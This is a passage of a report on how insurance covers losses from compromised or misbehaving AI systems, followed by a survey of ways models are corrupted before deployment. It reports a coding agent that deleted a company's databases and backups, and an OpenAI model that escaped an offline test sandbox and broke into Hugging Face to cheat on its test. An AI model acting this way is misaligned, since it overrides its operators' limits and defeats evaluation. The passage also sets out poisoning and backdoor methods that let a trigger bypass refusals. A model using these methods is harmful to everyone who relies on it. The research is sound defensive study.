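| Investigation, legal advice and notices to customers | An actual or reasonably suspected data breach or security breach | A suspected security failure, or a failure to handle or protect personal information properly |
| Claims from customers | A data breach or security breach | An error or omission that leads to such an incident |
| Lost income | A security breach | A malicious or fraudulent act that interrupts service |
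| Restoring data | A security breach | A network security failure |

PLF defines a data breach as the theft, loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal or third-party information. The definition depends on what happened to the information, so it can apply whether the thief used a stolen password or a persuasive email. Chubb achieves much the same result by covering a failure to protect the information.

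Under terms like PLF's, the retailer could call its insurer as soon as it reasonably suspected a leak. The insurer would supply a lawyer to work out whom the retailer must notify, and a security expert to find out what happened and help stop it. It would also pay for the notices, a call centre and credit monitoring for the people affected, but not for the retailer's own staff time. If customers sued or a regulator opened a case, the liability cover would pay for the defence and for damages or penalties, up to the policy's limit. The retailer could still claim if it rented the model, because PLF's breach response and liability cover includes systems that a contractor runs for the policyholder, though its cover for lost income doesn't.

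This is good evidence for the ordinary-risk view, at least for leaks. A policy written in 2019 can cover much of the cost of an attack that its drafters had probably never heard of. Some doubt remains about what older policies cover, and insurers have used it to sell clearer wording. In March 2024, Coalition widened its definition of a security failure or data breach to include cases where AI caused the failure, and described this as a clarification (Coalition, 2024). In its blog post, Coalition gives the example of a hospital chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing patient records, and warns that older policies "may fall short". Coalition has a commercial interest in saying so, but its decision to clarify the wording suggests that not everyone agreed on what the old wording meant. An exclusion for AI could also remove cover that a policy would otherwise provide, and more than 60 American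 insurance groups have filed to adopt one, according to *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026).

Leung and colleagues expect cyber policies to remain the main cover for attacks on AI systems, with the new AI policies adding cover for things like invented answers. They reason that cyber insurance has tended to absorb new attack methods, including ransomware, business compromise and attacks through suppliers. Many attacks on AI systems also involve stolen passwords, movement through a network and stolen data, all of which cyber policies already describe. They therefore think claims from prompt injection are less likely to move to AI policies, although sellers of those policies often describe such attacks as failures of a model's performance.

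The argument is persuasive about leaks, but it is a forecast. Leung and colleagues studied insurers' public statements and had no record of which claims insurers had paid. Insurers can also absorb an attack method without having charged enough for it.

### Losses with no intruder

In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases and their backups in nine seconds. The most recent remaining copy was three months old. Nobody had attacked the company, and the agent had used a valid access token with too many permissions. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses the case to argue that cyber policy wording "assumes an intruder". The more freedom a company gives its agents, the less likely its policy is to cover what goes wrong.

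That claim is too strong for leaked data, since neither PLF nor Chubb requires an intruder in those cases. It holds better for lost income. Under Chubb's sample wording, an interruption counts only if it comes from a malicious or fraudulent act, and the PocketOS agent was doing its assigned job badly. But Phillips writes that a typical cyber policy covers human error, and McCauley told the actuaries that cyber insurance had paid for interruptions from the CrowdStrike failure, which nobody intended. An insurer could treat an agent's mistake the same way if its policy wording allowed.

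A policy is harder to apply when it is unclear whether an act was malicious or accidental. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a new model on computers cut off from the internet. According to CyberCube, an agent running the model found unknown software flaws, used them to reach a machine that was online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal information that would help it cheat on the test. No person intended the break-in, so it is unclear whether it was malicious in the sense Chubb's wording requires. CyberCube says the breach is just as real either way, but an insurer whose policy distinguishes malice from accident still has to decide which it was.

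A claim should be easier to make when an attacker has compromised the model, but the policyholder first has to find out that this happened. If the retailer's assistant starts sending customers the wrong bank details, an attacker may have changed a document, someone may have corrupted the model at the provider, or the model may have made a mistake. The retailer can check its own documents, but if the model is hosted, the provider holds most of the other evidence. The retailer may then be unable to prove an attack, even if its policy would have covered one.

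## The dispute over excluding or covering these losses

An insurer that is unsure whether its policies cover losses from a compromised model has three options. It can add an exclusion, which removes AI losses from the policy. It can offer affirmative cover, which expressly includes them. Or it can leave the wording unchanged and accept silent AI exposure, the chance of having to pay for AI losses that the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes. Insurers faced the same choice over cyberattacks a few years ago.

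### The precedent of silent cyber

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and disabled their computers. Some victims claimed under property policies, which insurers had written with fires and floods in mind. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued in court for years that an exclusion for acts of war let them refuse to pay. Cyber losses hidden in other kinds of policy became known as "silent cyber". According to Leung and colleagues, Lloyd's responded with bulletins requiring property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered or excluded cyber losses.

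Insurers added cyber exclusions to ordinary policies and sold separate cyber policies to fill the gap. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, and the law firm Fenwick both see AI following the same course, but faster. However, this approach has at best partly succeeded. Trout and colleagues report that policies still define a "cyber event" in different ways, and that insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. Lloyd's made insurers choose between covering and excluding cyber losses, but that doesn't ensure that victims are paid.

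AI is also harder to separate from other causes. A dispute over silent cyber usually concerns whether a cyberattack caused an ordinary loss. Leung and colleagues point out that with AI, the parties may also have to decide whether it caused the loss, was a tool someone used, was the product that failed, or was merely present. If an intruder changes the bank details in the retailer's payment policy and the assistant passes them on to customers, a lawyer could argue for at least three of these.

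### The case for exclusion

In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard insurance forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which protect a business when others claim that it injured them or damaged their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own description of them:

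- **CG 40 47** removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a firm's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create "content or responses". Trout and colleagues note that this puts a chatbot in the same class as an agent that can move money. Lyons expects disputes over the phrase "arising out of", and gives the example of an AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. If the system only marks each item as a pass or a fail, the insurer and policyholder could argue about whether that is a "response".

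These general liability exclusions matter less for compromised models than the attention they have received suggests. A hijacked assistant usually leaks data or misdirects money, while general liability policies mostly cover physical harm and defamation. The exclusions would matter if an attacker made the assistant libel someone or took over an agent that runs machinery.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader, "absolute" exclusion for professional liability, directors' and officers' liability, and fiduciary liability policies. As Hinton describes it, the exclusion applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, dealings with AI vendors, staff training, public statements about AI, and even a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. If an attacker hijacked a software company's AI assistant and customers sued, the company would normally turn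 to its professional liability policy, but with Berkley's wording the policy would probably pay nothing.

Nobody has published figures for how many policies now contain these exclusions. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but according to Hinton, the RAND researchers had no data on how many insurers use ISO's AI exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know either. Regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues, but an insurer can file a form and never attach it to a policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption and thinks its extent will become clear only as policies come up for renewal. Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cover through definitions and application questions,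 which a count of exclusions would miss.

Lam gives the best practical argument for excluding AI. If underwriters can't exclude an AI risk they are unable to price, they might refuse the customer altogether, and a factory could then lose its cover for ordinary accidents. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover AI, but they also call exclusions a healthy correction, because insurers set the premiums for older policies without AI in mind. A company that knows it has no cover for AI can also look for some, or wait before giving an AI agent access to its bank account.

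The objections to excluding AI losses are mostly about the effect on customers. John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker that makes its money by arranging cover, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, argues that companies will adopt AI more slowly if insurers pull back. Exclusions also hurt insurers, because a firm that pays no AI claims learns nothing about them. McMullin thinks competition will deter some insurers from excluding AI, since such policies are less attractive now that nearly every business uses it.

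Much of the pressure to exclude AI-related losses has little to do with attackers. In a lawsuit database that RAND examined, 150 of 249 generative AI cases concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. But if an insurer adopts a broad exclusion because it fears copyright suits or false claims about AI, that exclusion will also apply to losses from a hijacked agent.

### Which tests of insurability a shared model fails

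The argument for exclusion is strongest where one failure could hit many customers. Leung and colleagues test this case against six criteria they condensed from a list the economist Baruch Berliner published in 1982.

| Criterion | Failure of a foundation model that many firms share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Customers neither choose nor foresee the date | Met |
| Insurers can estimate how likely and how large losses are | Providers publish reports on past incidents, but there are few to learn from | Partly met |
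| Losses are independent | Every firm using the model faces the same failure at once | Fails |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | The number of users is large and growing | Fails |
| Both sides can accept the price | A premium that reflected the worst case would be more than customers would pay | Fails |
| The policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose | Customers don't control the provider | Met |

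Leung and colleagues think the criteria of independence and price are the real obstacles to insuring these losses. By contrast, they think losses from invented answers in a single firm's deployment meet all six criteria.

Some of the verdicts need qualifying. Insurers cover burglary, even though burglars, like attackers, choose the date and may choose the most damaging one. The verdict on the largest loss concerns the total harm, but an insurer can cap its own share by putting a limit on each policy.

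A rough calculation supports the verdict on price, which was given without one. In the earlier example, an insurer with 1,000 hypothetical retailers needs about $13 million in reserve if their losses are independent and $400 million if one compromise would hit them all. If investors want 8% a year on that money, the smaller reserve costs about $1 million a year, and each retailer would pay about $9,000 to cover an expected loss of $8,000. The larger reserve costs $32 million a year, and each retailer would pay $40,000 for the same cover. A lower policy limit would reduce the premium, but the retailer would still pay five times the expected loss covered.

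This assumes the insurer has no other business. A big reinsurer that also covers storms and earthquakes can hold one reserve against all these losses, because they are unlikely to occur in the same year. That company can manage a $400 million loss, so whether the price criterion fails depends on how large a shared failure could be and on who sells the cover.

### The case for leaving policies silent

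RAND identified three groups of insurers, and the largest, according to Hinton, is those that have taken no position. RAND inferred this by elimination. A single insurer can also exclude AI in one type of policy and stay silent in another.

Cyber policies like PLF's can already pay for a leak through a hijacked assistant without mentioning AI. An insurer that leaves such wording alone avoids having to define a technology that may look different in a year, and avoids losing customers to a rival with more generous terms. Policyholders may also benefit, because American courts generally read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it.

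But they may have to go to court first. Hinton reports RAND's view that silence in a policy keeps cover possible and makes a dispute more likely. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, adds that the disputes could affect cyber, professional liability and third-party claims. McMullin says no leading case yet shows how courts will read the new exclusions, let alone the gaps around them. A retailer whose AI assistant has just leaked its customer list needs lawyers and investigators that week, and money from a lawsuit won two years later won't help it pay them at the time.

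Trout and colleagues are more worried about insurers. They estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. Insurers have charged nothing extra for this exposure, and they can't easily see it because they record the claims under cyber, professional liability or another heading. An insurer might not learn that a thousand of its customers depended on the same provider's model until that model fails. Trout and colleagues want regulators and Lloyd's to set a date for ending silent AI cover, as Lloyd's did for cyber.

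### What the new policies pay for

Demand for express cover seems strong. Trout and colleagues cite a Geneva Association report in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Survey answers don't commit anyone to buying, but several companies now sell such cover. Hinton and Leung and colleagues describe the main products, based on insurers' public statements.

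| Seller | Form | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Backs a guarantee that a seller of AI gives its customers; on sale since 2018 | Poor performance, invented answers, bias, and privacy or copyright violations |
| Armilla | Separate liability policy, up to $25 million | Errors by models and failures of agents |
| AIUC | Separate liability policy, up to $50 million, tied to an audit | Agents' invented answers, copyright infringement and data leaks |
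| Coalition | Part of a cyber policy | Security failures involving AI; fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes |
| AXA XL | Addition for firms that develop their own AI | Poisoned training data, use of data without the rights to it, and breaches of the EU's AI Act |

These products would cover the same attack differently. Munich Re's cover depends on how well the model performs, so a customer might in principle be able to claim for a corrupted model without proving that anyone attacked it. Coalition's cover depends on a security failure, so it is better suited to a hijacked assistant that leaks data than to a model whose answers have quietly become worse.

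Of the five policies, only AXA XL's is described here as mentioning poisoning, and it would help a bank that trains its own fraud detector. The furniture retailer rents its model and has no training data to insure. If someone poisoned the provider's data, the retailer would have to seek cover under another policy.

The limits would be ample for one retailer, but Trout and colleagues say they are 10 to 100 times too low for the largest companies, and that the cover is expensive and hard to get. They think policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

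### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

To see how the whole market treats AI, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from public security catalogues with 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, 6 older kinds of policy (such as cyber and crime), and 6 sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairings, three people read product pages, regulatory filings and press reports, then decided whether the item covered the threat, excluded it, was silent on it or had no public position. Language models helped find sources but did not make these decisions. Where the three people still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious answer.

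They found no public position in 969 pairings. Of the other 461, they classed 52.7% as covered, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded.

The 52.7% measures what insurers advertise rather than what they pay, because the coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. They call the figure an upper bound. A new product with few customers also counts as much as standard cyber insurance, and more than half of the items are on the list because they cover AI. Cover can therefore account for most of the classified pairings even though, by Trout and colleagues' estimate, over 90% of the exposure is silent.

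The counts for exclusions, by contrast, may be too low. The coders marked Verisk's forms as excluding only the 3 threats that the public wording directly captures, and Berkley's as excluding 39. A court that read "arising out of" broadly could apply Verisk's exclusions to many more threats.

The map is more useful for comparing one threat with another. Eight products publicly cover data poisoning, the same number that cover invented answers, but none expressly covers the failure of a foundation model that many firms share. A few do not mention it, which means only that a single customer might have an arguable claim.

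The problems that insurers often cover aren't always common ones. A companion study by some of the same researchers compared the map with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy that had no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

### Insurers as inspectors

Trout and colleagues think insurers can reduce AI risks as well as pay for them. An insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to prevent them, and it can require precautions before it sells a policy. Property insurers did this with electricity when they helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Its mark became an informal test of whether insurers would cover a product. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Their jointly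 owned insurer gave discounts for good results, and serious incidents became much rarer.

For AI, they propose regular audits and simulated attacks, perhaps every quarter, because models and attack methods change too fast for a yearly questionnaire. An underwriter could also apply what they call the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, see private data, and either communicate externally or make important changes inside the company. The retailer's assistant would break this rule if it could send its own replies, because it reads strangers' emails and looks up customer records. The insurer might then require a person to approve each reply, or charge more. Eventually, model providers could send insurers records of how customers use their models, much as some car insurers track driving.

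Cyber insurance offers some evidence that careful selection of customers and security requirements reduce losses. Trout and colleagues infer this from insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums that goes on claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap between the best-performing quarter of groups and the worst grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged. But sorting insurers by their results will produce a gap anyway, and luck alone could widen it in a year of heavy losses.

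Trout and colleagues cite a more persuasive German survey, which found that cyber losses rose over four years by about 70% at insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. But the businesses that bought insurance may have been more careful from the start. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt whether cyber insurers have reduced harm, partly because insurance can encourage criminals by making attacks more profitable.

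Trout's employer, the AI insurer AIUC, would benefit if other insurers took this advice. AIUC also maintains AIUC-1, one of the four standards the paper compares. The paper rates only AIUC-1 as requiring set scores in performance tests. It discloses the conflict, and the other co-authors take no position on AIUC-1's merits.

Inspection also works best on things that the customer controls. The retailer can restrict its agent, but it can't check the provider's training data. Trout and colleagues advocate affirmative cover, but for now they recommend that ordinary AI policies exclude losses that begin with the provider, which are the ones that worry people most. The exclusion would apply to outages, invented answers and other defects that come from the underlying model. They recommend it because three providers account for over 80% of the business market.

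Such an exclusion is easy to write but hard to apply. When the retailer's assistant sends out the wrong bank details, the policy might cover the loss if an intruder had edited a document, but not if someone had corrupted the model at the provider. To tell which had happened, an investigator would have to run the same requests through the model without the retailer's software, then check the retrieved documents and the retailer's instructions. Trout and colleagues say the exclusion is effectively unenforceable without good logs.

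### Who could carry the shared loss

If insurers exclude the failure of a shared model, the loss falls on the companies that deploy it unless someone else agrees to cover it. The model providers are the obvious candidates because they have the most control over the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud already promise business customers some protection against intellectual property claims, but Leung and colleagues don't expect providers to accept open-ended liability for everything customers do with their models.

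Model providers might not be able to pay for these losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It also disclosed uncapped promises to compensate others. Its insurance had not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Even if a thousand customers could all claim from one provider, their losses would still occur together, and if the provider went bankrupt, they could lose both their compensation and access to the model.

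A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could take two forms. Trout and colleagues want the leading AI companies to insure one another against catastrophes, as nuclear operators do. Each company would then have a financial reason to inspect the others, but only a few members would share a very large loss. Leung and colleagues consider mutuals for organizations that deploy AI in the same industry. These mutuals would pay for routine losses themselves and buy reinsurance for the worst. If most members used the same model, they would all need help at the same time, so the reinsurance would matter more than the mutual.

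Insurers could also share the loss through a reinsurance pool, as they have for terrorism. Each would contribute, and the pool would pay when total claims from a named incident at a provider passed a set level. Leung and colleagues think it would be hard to decide who belongs in such a pool, now that companies of every kind use AI.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors from outside insurance. Investors put up money in advance and earn a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of their money if a defined event occurs. The contract needs a trigger that everyone can observe, such as an outage of a certain length or the withdrawal of a model. Leung and colleagues say nobody has found a trigger that closely matches insured losses. A poisoned model would fit such triggers especially badly, because it could stay online and keep answering while losses grew. The bonds are also expensive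 because investors have to put up the full amount. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

Leung and colleagues expect government support to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer limited cover for catastrophes of up to about $50 billion, but almost none beyond that. For larger losses they point to the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs any losses above that. The scheme has so far made the government a modest profit. The American terrorism insurance scheme is closer to a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged people to take more risk.

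## Whether a model can be corrupted before it reaches its users

Every plan for sharing the cost of a failure at a provider assumes that an attacker could cause such a failure. An attacker who wanted to corrupt the furniture retailer's model before the retailer used it could target the text the model learns from, the examples that refine it, its stored weights, the site developers download it from, or the libraries that load it and carry requests to it. Each target requires a different kind of access. Researchers have changed models with a small amount of planted text, but in the attacks that companies reported in 2026, intruders mostly targeted libraries and passwords.

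### Training data

Providers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text that comes mostly from the public web. Anyone can influence this text by publishing a web page that the provider then collects and keeps, so an attacker doesn't need to break into the provider's systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set.

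Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, so an attacker who needed 0.1% would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour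 that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They intended the model to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

The researchers tested the attack by adding the trigger to 300 prompts and measuring the perplexity of the replies, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training data, and the largest, where they made up 0.00016%.

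One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. If this holds for larger models, poisoning will get easier, because an attacker will need the same few hundred documents and have more places to put them.

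But this is still a long way from a working attack on a commercial model. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters and train on far more text. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 250 of these documents would contribute about 3 tokens in every 100 million, and Souly and colleagues did not test a proportion nearly that low.

A thief would also gain little from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and might prefer one that makes the retailer's assistant change the bank details in a reply whenever an email contains a certain phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make a model take harmful actions, and they don't know whether more complex behaviour would require more documents.

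A backdoor might not survive later training either. After pretraining, providers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues say they haven't shown that an attack can last through a realistic version of this training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. In one earlier study, gibberish backdoors did last, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters and the larger ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size. In another, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but the researchers had added them after pretraining. When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia models at least 1,700 more steps of clean training, the language backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

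The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get past the filters that providers use to remove duplicates and low-quality text. A page that ends in several hundred random tokens should be fairly easy to catch, but a page of fluent prose with an odd phrase in it would be harder.

The retailer has little chance of finding a backdoor by testing, because its test questions won't contain the trigger. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 million billion three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 250 years. Someone who holds the weights can instead look for signs of the backdoor inside the model, but a retailer that rents its model can't.

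### Fine-tuning data

Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, many of which pair a request with a good answer. Getting malicious examples into this set is harder than publishing a web page. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but say that researchers have studied this possibility less.

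They also tested what an attacker could do with that access. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary requests, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions containing a trigger followed by harmful answers. The resulting model refused harmful questions unless the trigger was present. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers got the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the service OpenAI sells to the public.

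This backdoor is more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, and harder to notice. The poisoned Llama model did about as well on standard tests of ability as one fine-tuned on clean data. It also kept refusing when the researchers tried a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried something similar would have seen nothing wrong.

A deployer that fine-tunes its own model takes on some of this risk. If a retailer trains on old customer emails and its staff's replies, customers will have written much of the data, but the model learns to imitate the staff's replies. An intruder who can edit the retailer's files is therefore a bigger danger than a customer with a grudge. The retailer can at least inspect the data, keep a dated copy and compare the model's answers before and after training.

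A model's users can't inspect the data its provider trained it on, and the companies that supply this data can be attacked too. Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) says that Mercor confirmed a breach in spring 2026 and mentions unconfirmed reports that some customers' datasets may have been compromised. The reports are about theft, but an intruder who can copy a dataset can sometimes edit it. Only Mercor or its customers could rule that out, by comparing the data with earlier copies.

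### Weights held by a provider

To steal a closed model, an attacker has to read the weights from the provider's private store and move very large files out without being stopped. Tampering with the model requires write access to the store or to the channel that delivers updates. An insider may already have this access, while an outsider would probably need to steal it from an employee.

Stealing a model doesn't change the retailer's assistant. The provider loses a valuable asset, and the thief gets a copy that runs without the provider's monitoring. The thief could train the copy to stop refusing harmful requests, or search it privately for jailbreaks and then try them on companies that rent the original.

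Tampering with a model could affect all its customers. An attacker with write access could add a backdoor after the provider had finished training and testing, so data filters and later training would not stop it. This is probably the most powerful attack on a model and one of the hardest to carry out.

An intrusion at Anthropic gives some evidence about how well providers separate model weights from their other systems. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the intruders hadn't reached model weights, source code or conversations,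 and that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so neither is a neutral source. If Anthropic's account is right, its office systems were easier to enter than its customers might have hoped, but entering them did not give access to the weights. The account does not show whether the weights would withstand an attack aimed at them.

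A provider can check stored weights with a hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the weights. If the serving software compares the model's hash with the recorded one each time it loads the model, it can refuse an edited version. The check can't detect poisoning that happened before the provider recorded the hash, and it fails if the intruder can replace the recorded hash too. The retailer doesn't see any of this, and comparing the model's answers over time wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

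### Public repositories

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a model. An attacker can upload a corrupted copy of a popular model under a similar name and wait for careless developers to download it. Taking over a trusted publisher's account would reach many more developers, but the attacker would need the publisher's password or access token.

Guy Carpenter counted more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, which are easy to mistake for poisoned ones. Some file formats for weights can also hold program code, which runs when a developer loads the file. An attacker can use such a file to take over the developer's computer, whether or not the model inside gives good answers. Newer formats hold only the weights and a description of them, which prevents this attack but not a backdoor in the weights themselves. A virus scanner can't detect such a backdoor either, because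 it looks for suspicious code.

Repositories can also be breached, as when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

A deployer that downloads its model can refuse file formats that allow executable code and compare the file's hash with the one the publisher lists. A matching hash shows that the deployer has the file the publisher posted, but an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account can post an altered file with a matching hash.

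### The libraries around the model

Even a sound model needs other software to load it and send it requests. To corrupt this software, an attacker usually needs the credentials of a person or system that can publish it. In the PyTorch attack of December 2022, the attacker did not need such credentials. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name as one of PyTorch's own components to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that most Python developers install from, and some developers' machines downloaded it instead of the real component.

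A larger attack in March 2026 hit LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets an application use more than 100 models through one interface. The attackers began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its release process. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), someone had taken a privileged access token from Trivy's developers in late February. The developers replaced their credentials, but not all at once, and a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish malicious versions of Trivy from 19 March. LiteLLM's release process automatically installed the latest version of Trivy.

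On 24 March the attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers bypassed the normal release process and that the source code on GitHub was not compromised. The added code searched computers for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a website whose name imitated LiteLLM's. In the second version, this code ran whenever Python started, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM.

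LiteLLM and PyPI, the two organisations with the best view of the incident, disagree about how long it lasted. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the compromised versions after about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, give the same figure in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which people and automated systems downloaded the compromised versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI's figure is more plausible. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so there would have been only about 68,000 installs of all versions combined in 40 minutes.

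Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying an older version may have received the malware, including people who installed another AI tool that depends on LiteLLM. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were safe, as were users of its official container image (a ready-made package of the software), which used fixed versions of its components. SOCRadar says a bug in the malware helped expose the attack by using up infected machines' memory, which led engineers to look for the cause.

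Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, a user database, video interviews and passports. Nolan reports that Mercor didn't answer questions about these claims.

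Larger totals have circulated since, but they count organisations whose credentials were exposed. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* attributes its figure to an estimate by the security company CloudSEK. SOCRadar, another security company, examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 95% of them appeared in the stolen data before the bad LiteLLM versions went online, so most of this exposure probably came from Trivy. SOCRadar also cites an assessment by the EU's cyber response team that intruders used the Trivy attack to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. An insurer can't treat all 2,500 organisations as LiteLLM victims, and some may not be victims at all, since someone may have copied a key without using it.

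The thieves got keys to AI services. OpenAI keys appear in the records of 157 organisations. A thief with a retailer's key can use the model at the retailer's expense, but can't change the model for anyone else.

An attacker who controls software like LiteLLM could alter a model's replies as well as steal keys. When a company runs the software as a gateway, every prompt and reply passes through it, so altered code could change the account number in one reply in a thousand while the model itself worked correctly. The company would find it hard to tell this from a corrupted model.

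A mistake by LiteLLM's own developers shows how easily a change in a gateway can go unnoticed. In July, a new version stopped some customers from reusing stored work when they ran Anthropic's coding tool through Amazon's cloud. According to LiteLLM, the answers remained correct, but the affected teams' daily spending rose to two or three times its usual level. The fix came after six days. An attacker who altered replies might not raise costs, so customers might not have even that clue.

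In May attackers had published a malicious version of the Python package that developers use to call the models of Mistral AI, a French provider. The attack was part of a campaign that hit more than 170 other packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM itself was unaffected because it calls Mistral's models without that package. Again, the attackers had altered the software that customers use to reach a model, and the model itself was on Mistral's servers.

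### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers compromised it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how. In May, someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

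An attacker used the key on 10 October. The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes, and this token belonged to the owner of the company's whole GitHub account. The attacker took it, then collected tokens from two engineers. A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

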